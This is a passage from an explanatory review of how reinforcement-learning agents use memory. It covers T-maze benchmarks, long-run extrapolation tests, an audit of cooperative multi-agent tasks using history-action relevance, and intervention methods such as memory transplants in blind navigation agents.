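| Always 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
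| Random, 1 to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Random, 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The LSTM's results are strong evidence that it replaced old cues. If each cue is an independent coin flip, an agent that guesses gets all ten corridors right in about one in 1,000 episodes. The LSTM got all ten right every time with random lengths.

Random corridor lengths made the Endless T-Maze harder for FFM, whereas they had made MiniGrid-Memory look easier for the transformer. One reason is that successes in short corridors raise the average score in MiniGrid-Memory, while one wrong turn in any corridor is enough to fail an episode of the Endless T-Maze. Another possible reason is that corridors of equal length let an agent learn to look back a fixed number of steps, which fails when the lengths vary.

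The low scores are harder to explain as a failure to replace old cues. An agent that remembered only the first cue and always followed it would pass three corridors a quarter of the time, because each later cue has an even chance of matching the first. FFM never passed three random-length corridors, so it did worse than such an agent would. It probably had not learned some other part of the task, such as when to turn. The memoryless agent had a similar problem, since it scored 0.24 in a single random-length corridor, where guessing should give 0.50.

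The gated transformer's scores with random lengths are close to chance, which is 0.50 for one corridor, 0.125 for three and 0.03 for five. It apparently guessed even in the single corridor, which had no old cue to replace and fit easily within its context of 100 steps. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the sparse rewards made its training unstable. With ten corridors of five steps each, it succeeded in 61% of episodes, so it can learn to follow new cues at least some of the time.

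Differences in training also make the ranking less reliable. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately and used different software for different agents. The LSTM's bonus for varied actions was 100 times as large as the one for FFM and SHM. The comparison among recurrent networks is more convincing. A plain recurrent network, which has no gates to control what it keeps, succeeded in only a few of the tests with new numbers of corridors. A GRU did better, and an LSTM did better than the GRU.

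Shchendrigin and colleagues also built Color-Cubes, a grid task in which an agent has to fetch cubes of named colours while other cubes sometimes jump to new positions. With three cubes, every agent scored zero, so the result can't distinguish one kind of memory from another. A version with the colours always visible would be needed to show whether the agents could do the task at all.

### Changing a cue instead of replacing it

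A later observation can also change what an old cue means. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases by what happens to the correct answer. If the answer stays the same, the agent only has to retain it. If a new cue determines the answer regardless of the old cue, the agent has to rewrite its memory. In all other cases, the agent must combine the old answer with the new observation, which they call experience fusion.

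In the Rune T-Maze, an agent sees a cue for "left" and later steps on a rune that inverts it, so it has to turn right. The agent can flip its stored answer at once and forget the original cue, so one bit of memory is enough. If another rune can restore the original cue, the agent has to keep both the cue and the current answer, which takes two bits. The most complicated set of runes requires ten memory states, or a little over three bits. The corridor is ten steps long in every case, so the agent has to remember more over the same distance.

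The ALER agent, an LSTM with ten extra memory slots, succeeded in at least 99% of episodes with every set of runes. It also reached at least 82% in all 16 versions of the Endless T-Maze. FFM, SHM and the gated transformer scored lowest on rune sets that required at least four memory states. This suggests that an agent can remember over a given distance and still fail when it has to do more with the information.

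### Running agents past their training length

The ALER agent kept succeeding in corridors up to three times as long as those it trained on. Agents with a learned store of observations had extrapolated much further in a simple T-maze, from 16 steps to a million. Both tasks involved remembering a cue in a corridor. Wang, Xue and colleagues tested whether agents could keep working for much longer than their training episodes in tasks with more to learn.

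Their agent, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), collects up to 32 steps in a buffer. When the buffer is full, a transformer condenses those steps and the old summary into a new summary of four vectors, and the agent empties the buffer. The researchers trained RSM and several other agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000 steps without further training.

In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent searches an 8 × 8 room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It starts again after each attempt, with the key and door in the same places. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in a maze without knowing which action moves it in which direction. The table shows how many doors or goals the agents reached in 500 steps.

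| Agent | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | Goals, last 500 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Transformer with 40-step window | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| RSM trained without a summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

At the training length, RSM, the GRU and Memo found almost the same number of doors. After 4,000 steps, RSM found more than four times as many as Memo. A test that stopped at 500 steps would not have shown this difference.

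Even so, a long run may require only short recall. By the end, RSM was reaching a door about every 11 steps, and it found the key and door again on each attempt. It could therefore rely on what it had learned in the previous attempt, without remembering anything from thousands of steps earlier. The summary still mattered because the buffer emptied every 32 steps, and without the summary the agent reached only 2.9 doors. The run shows that RSM can keep refreshing useful information for a long time.

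The summary mattered much less in MazeRunner. The agent can see its own position, the nearby walls and the coordinates of the goals, and it can learn what its actions do from a few recent moves. The version without a summary reached 19.2 goals, or 72% of RSM's total. The GRU reached 19.1, so its score is weak evidence that it used anything older than the last 32 steps.

The other agents' poor late scores may have causes other than forgetting. When the researchers erased Memo's memory at the start of every MazeRunner attempt, it reached 22.2 goals in the last 500 steps instead of 1.8. Agents had trained on only one attempt per maze, so training had not prepared them for a memory full of earlier attempts. The transformer with full history did badly even when its memory was erased, so accumulated history cannot be the only cause of its poor scores.

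In CountRecall, a version of POPGym's card-counting task, an agent can make up for lost information. When the first card of the kind in question had left the buffer, RSM was right 98.6% of the time, and the version without a summary was still right 53.8% of the time. This version received its last answer and reward as inputs, so it may have guessed a count, learned from the reward whether the guess was correct, and continued counting from there.

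Wang, Xue and colleagues also moved the key and the door every 500 steps without resetting the agents' memory. RSM averaged 9.4 doors per new room, while no other agent averaged more than 1.9. But RSM reached a door in only 34% of the new rooms, compared with 72% for the version without a summary, even though that version could not remember the way back. RSM apparently kept searching in the wrong places because it still had information about the old room.

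## Measuring whether actions depend on past observations

An agent can retain information that doesn't help it, as the RSM agent apparently did after the key and the door moved. It therefore helps to ask separately whether an agent's internal state contains information about the past, whether that information changes its actions, and whether the change in its actions raises its return.

Suppose a recurrent network still stores the cue's colour when it reaches the two doors at the end of the corridor, but always opens the upper one. The stored colour has no effect on its action. Suppose another agent chooses a door based on the colour of a poster it passed halfway down the corridor, and that colour is unrelated to the reward. This agent's action depends on a past observation, but it earns no more on average than an agent that guesses.

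Researchers have used several methods to answer these questions.

| Method | What the researcher changes | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting past events from the agent's state | Nothing | The state contains the information |
| Mutual information between history and action | Nothing | Actions vary with the history |
| Gradients with respect to old observations | Nothing | A tiny change to an old observation would alter the output |
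| Altering an old observation | The agent's past inputs | The alteration affects later actions |
| Shortening or transplanting a memory | The agent's state | The contents of the memory affect performance |
| Training with and without memory | The network | The design affects the return |

Predictions from an agent's state and measures of mutual information are correlational, because they only analyse recordings of what the agent did. Altering an observation, changing a memory or training a different network is an intervention, so it can show cause and effect. Gradients fall in between, since the researcher calculates the effect of a very small change without making it.

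### An audit of 37 cooperative scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measured how much actions depend on history and how much memory helps in tasks where several agents work together. A Dec-POMDP is the formal model of such a task when each agent sees only part of the world. Their 37 scenarios come from MPE (simple particle worlds), SMAX (StarCraft-like battles), Overcooked (a cooking game), Hanabi (a card game) and MaBrax (in which different agents control different parts of one simulated body).

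The experiment compared feed-forward agents, which have no memory, with recurrent agents. Each type was trained with ten random seeds, and the training settings were tuned for each scenario. Most scenarios used two versions of PPO. For each matched pair of runs, the feed-forward agent's return was subtracted from the recurrent agent's return.

A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checked whether the differences favoured memory. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. If memory made no difference, the recurrent agents would score higher in all of ten pairs only once in 1,024 times. Tessera and colleagues counted a gain when the probability of getting a result at least that favourable by chance was below 5%.

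### History-action relevance at the two doors

Their measure of dependence is history-action relevance, or HAR. If H is the history, O the current observation and A the action, then

HAR = I(H; A | O) = S(A | O) − S(A | O, H).

Here I is mutual information and S is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula compares the uncertainty about the action given only the current observation with the uncertainty given both the observation and the history. Dividing HAR by S(A | O) gives a normalised score between 0 and 1.

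The next table applies the formula at the two doors, where every agent has the same observation. The cue and the poster are each independently red or green with equal probability.

| How the agent chooses | Uncertainty given the observation | Uncertainty given the history too | HAR | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Follows the cue 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.9 |
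| Follows the poster | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Chooses at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always opens the upper door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that follows the poster has the same HAR as one that follows the cue, so a high HAR does not show that the agent uses the right information. An agent can also succeed with a low HAR. The memoryless agent in Déletang and colleagues' wide corridor stayed near one wall, so its current observation already revealed its choice. Its HAR at the end would be zero, although it almost always succeeded.

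In the audit, H was the recurrent network's hidden state or, for a feed-forward agent, a window of earlier observations. Tessera and colleagues estimated the information from samples, which can give a positive value even when there is no dependence. As a baseline, they shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and repeated the calculation. They counted actions as dependent on past observations if the original value exceeded the shuffled average.

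### Dependence everywhere, gains in 16 scenarios

All 37 scenarios passed the test for dependence on history, but memory raised the return in only 16, or 43%.

| Suite | Scenarios | Actions depend on history | Memory raises the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
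| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The evidence that actions depend on past observations is weaker than it looks. A feed-forward agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true HAR must be zero. But the normalised estimate for feed-forward agents was 0.03 on the SMAX map 5m_vs_6m and 0.07 on 3s5z. One set of recurrent agents scored only 0.05 on 3s5z.

The shuffled baseline may not catch this error, because shuffling the actions breaks their link to the current observation as well as to the history. Successive observations tend to be similar, so if the estimate does not fully account for the current observation, the measured effect of the past will include some of that observation's influence. Shuffling actions only among steps with similar observations would be a better test.

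The threshold is also low, because a scenario passes if any agent in any training set-up exceeds the shuffled average. If actions did not depend on past observations, and each of four set-ups had an independent 50% chance of exceeding its average, at least one would do so 15 times out of 16. Some scenarios did fail similar tests of other quantities, so a threshold this low can still exclude scenarios.

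The comparison of returns is more informative, but 43% is not the share of benchmarks that need memory. The five Overcooked V1 layouts are fully observable by design, so memory cannot raise the best possible return in them. Without them, the share is 16 of 32, or half.

The Hanabi result is harder to interpret. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and have to work out what they hold from hints. To understand why a partner gave a hint, a player may need to know what the table looked like at the time. The median gain from memory was 0.279 points in a game with a maximum score of 25, which was not statistically significant. Tessera and colleagues say that the algorithms failed to make meaningful use of the recurrent network, so the lack of a significant gain may be a training failure.

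In one MaBrax Ant scenario, the recurrent agents' median return was 1,028 points lower than the feed-forward agents'. A recurrent agent could in principle ignore its history and match a feed-forward agent, so the gap must come from learning or network design.

In MPE, HAR alone did not predict which tasks had larger gains. Simple Spread, where agents have to cover different landmarks, had the highest HAR of the three tasks but the smallest gain, at 2.5. In Speaker-Listener, where one agent guides another, HAR was about 0.10 and the gain was 14.8. The gains are not directly comparable because the tasks are scored differently.

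The audit also measured whether adding one agent's history to a teammate's own history helps predict the teammate's action. It helped in 26 scenarios, including one of five Overcooked V1 layouts and nine of eleven V2 layouts. The designers of V2 deliberately hid information between teammates, and the measure detected this change. But recurrence did not significantly improve performance on any V2 layout. An agent may lack information that its teammate has and be unable to recover it from its own past.

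### StarCraft battles without observations

Some cooperative tasks do not require agents to observe their environment. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their identity and the step number, and compared them with agents that received the full observation history.

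On maps such as 2s3z and 3s5z, agents without observations did as well as agents with them. They did worse overall, but there were only four maps on which neither of the two training algorithms produced a good policy without observations. The units start in the same places in every episode and the battles vary little, so agents can often win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. To follow that sequence, they need to know the current timestep, but they don't need to remember earlier observations.

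Ellis and colleagues also had a network predict trained agents' value estimates from the step number alone, with every feature hidden. Its error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because a small difference in value can decide which action is best. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.5, a 5% error is enough to confuse them.

These results complicate the later audit, in which memory helped on all nine original maps of SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC. The two largest median gains, 1.24 and 1.17, came on 2s3z and 3s5z, which Ellis and colleagues' clock-only agents could play. On three maps where those agents had failed, the gains were only 0.17 to 0.36.

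If the feed-forward agents in the audit did not receive the step number, the recurrent agents may have gained partly by counting steps. The pattern could also arise because gains can be small on hard maps, where every agent scores badly. Giving the feed-forward agents the step number would help distinguish these explanations.

Ellis and colleagues responded to their findings with SMACv2, which randomises the units and their starting positions. Agents that observed only the timestep could no longer learn to win. The researchers also proposed a stricter standard for hidden information in cooperative tasks, under which one agent must observe something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent cannot infer from its own observation. Such a task requires agents to reveal information to each other, which is different from requiring them to remember it.

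### Conventions that replace memory

Agents that train together can do without memory by settling on fixed habits. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) show this with the Prediction Game in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions, and the team earns reward for correct predictions.

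Blind agents, which received no observations, did almost as well as the others. The researchers then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed fixed cycles of actions.

| Agent | Original team | Two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind feed-forward agent cannot observe or remember anything, so it chooses actions with the same probabilities at every step. Its score of 9.23 is strong evidence that the original game requires neither observations nor memory. If each agent always chooses the same action, the others can learn to predict that action in training and don't need to observe it.

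The fall in scores after the replacement shows that the agents relied on their partners' habits. It does not show that the recurrent agents could not use memory, because they had never trained with such partners. The researchers also trained new agents with the fixed partners from the start. These partners began each episode at a random point in their cycles, so an agent had to observe them to know what came next. The recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, while the feed-forward agents did worse and the blind agents failed.

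The same paper measured the information shared by a recurrent network's hidden state and its action. It was 32% of the maximum possible in Hanabi and 33% on a SMACv2-style map in SMAX. Despite this similar dependence, recurrent agents had no real advantage in Hanabi and a large one in SMAX. Unlike HAR, this measure does not subtract what the current observation explains, so part of each figure may reflect that observation rather than past ones.

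### Old observations that still affect value

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* uses games that come in visible and hidden versions. In the visible versions, the current screen shows everything relevant, so an agent has no reason to use earlier screens. Wang, He and colleagues measured whether trained agents used them anyway.

They used gradients, which show how much a network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Let gₜ be the total size of these effects for the observation at step t on the agent's value estimates at the current step n. The share belonging to step t is

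δₜ = gₜ / (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ).

If three observations have effects of 1, 1 and 2, their shares of the total are 25%, 25% and 50%. Wang, He and colleagues rescaled episodes of different lengths to a common 0-to-1 scale and averaged the shares. They call the result recall density.

In the visible games, all of the density should fall on the latest observation, but observations from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial share in every game and with every memory network. Wang, He and colleagues call this value smearing, because the networks spread value over observations that provide no useful information.

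The same pattern appeared with PPO, and with DQN in the three games tested. It also persisted in a pole-balancing game with the discount factor set to zero, so the network had to predict only the next reward. The difficulty of predicting distant rewards therefore cannot fully explain the pattern.

Recall density measures the relative influence of past observations, so an observation can have a large share of the total even if its effect is very small. It also measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. For example, a network might respond strongly to a change from red to green but hardly at all to a slightly different shade of red.

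An old observation can also change an agent's value estimates without changing its action. If an old screen raises the values of two actions from 5 and 4 to 6 and 5, the agent still prefers the first. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that value smearing may partly explain why memory lowered returns in the visible games, but they say they have not proved it.

### Adding noise to the past

To test whether old observations can change actions, Wang, He and colleagues recorded episodes and added noise to a single frame. They replayed the altered episode through the network and compared its later choices with the original ones. They also subtracted the average value of all actions from each action's value at each step, which removes changes that affect every action equally.

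One noisy frame could change the agent's preferred action many steps later, and in the pole-balancing game it could still do so after 50 and 100 steps. The replay left every later observation unchanged, so the agent's memory must have carried the effect forward.

Noise produces images unlike any the agent has seen, and the part of the network that processes images might handle them badly. In another test, the researchers instead shuffled the first few observations of an episode. Each image was familiar and only the order was unusual, but the value estimates and choices of both the transformer and recurrent agents still changed.

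These interventions give stronger evidence than a correlation that the past affects actions, but they show how an agent acts when its history is abnormal. A noisy frame may disturb an agent that would not have used the original frame. This sensitivity is a weakness in the visible games, because the agent should choose the same action there whatever came before.

### Blind agents that use long histories

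The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* had good reason to use past observations. They had to reach a goal in an unfamiliar house, and at each step they received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, so they had to find walls by bumping into them. Their high success rate does not by itself show that they remembered a map. A simple wall-following program reached every goal when an oracle told it which way to turn, although its routes were less efficient than the agents'.

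The researchers tested how far back the agents' memory mattered by repeatedly clearing the LSTM's state and giving it only the latest k observations. Performance improved as k increased to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average.

Clearing the state is an intervention, but it also puts a trained network in an unfamiliar condition. An agent trained with a long history may fail with a short one, even if another agent could learn to do the task with the short one. The researchers therefore also trained agents with limited histories. Even with 256 steps, the longest limit they could train, the agent did not match the one with unlimited history.

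They then had one agent walk from the start to the goal, copied its final LSTM state into a second agent trained to use such memories, and placed the second agent at the start. The second agent took shortcuts and skipped many of the first agent's detours. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This measure compares successful routes with the shortest one and counts failures as zero.

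About 9 percentage points of that improvement must have come from something other than the memory, such as differences in training. The researchers also tested agents that began with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network following the same route. The real memory raised efficiency by 13 points over these controls, which puts the controls at about 72%. This gain is strong evidence that the memory contained useful information about the house. The memory was just as useful for travelling from the goal back to the start, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat.

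Other tests measured what the memory contained. A separate network used the agent's final state to predict which nearby areas were free of obstacles. Its predicted maps overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it used the state of an untrained agent. Like the predictions of object positions in Memory Maze, this result shows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it. The transplant provides evidence of use, because changing the memory changed how well an agent travelled.

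When the researchers predicted the agent's earlier positions from its memory state, they were less accurate for detours than for the rest of the route. An agent can therefore depend on hundreds of past steps while losing many of the details.

### Dependence on the past and recall of an event

None of these measurements alone shows that an agent recalls a particular event. An action can depend on the past because the agent has counted steps, kept a rough average of what it saw, or carried forward an irrelevant disturbance. The blind agents clearly used long histories, but their results do not show that they remembered any particular collision.

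Measuring the information between a named event and the action is more specific than HAR, but it can still mislead. If the poster in the corridor matches the cue's colour in 90% of episodes, an agent that looks only at the poster opens the correct door 90% of the time, and its action carries 0.53 bits of information about the cue. An agent that remembers the cue but makes a mistake 10% of the time would produce the same numbers.

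To distinguish an agent that remembers the cue from one that follows the poster, the auditor records an episode, changes only the cue from red to green, and replays the observations. The first agent will usually switch doors, while the second will not. Because the replay follows the original route, the agent cannot store the new colour in its position, so a switch at the doors shows that it carried the colour in its internal state.
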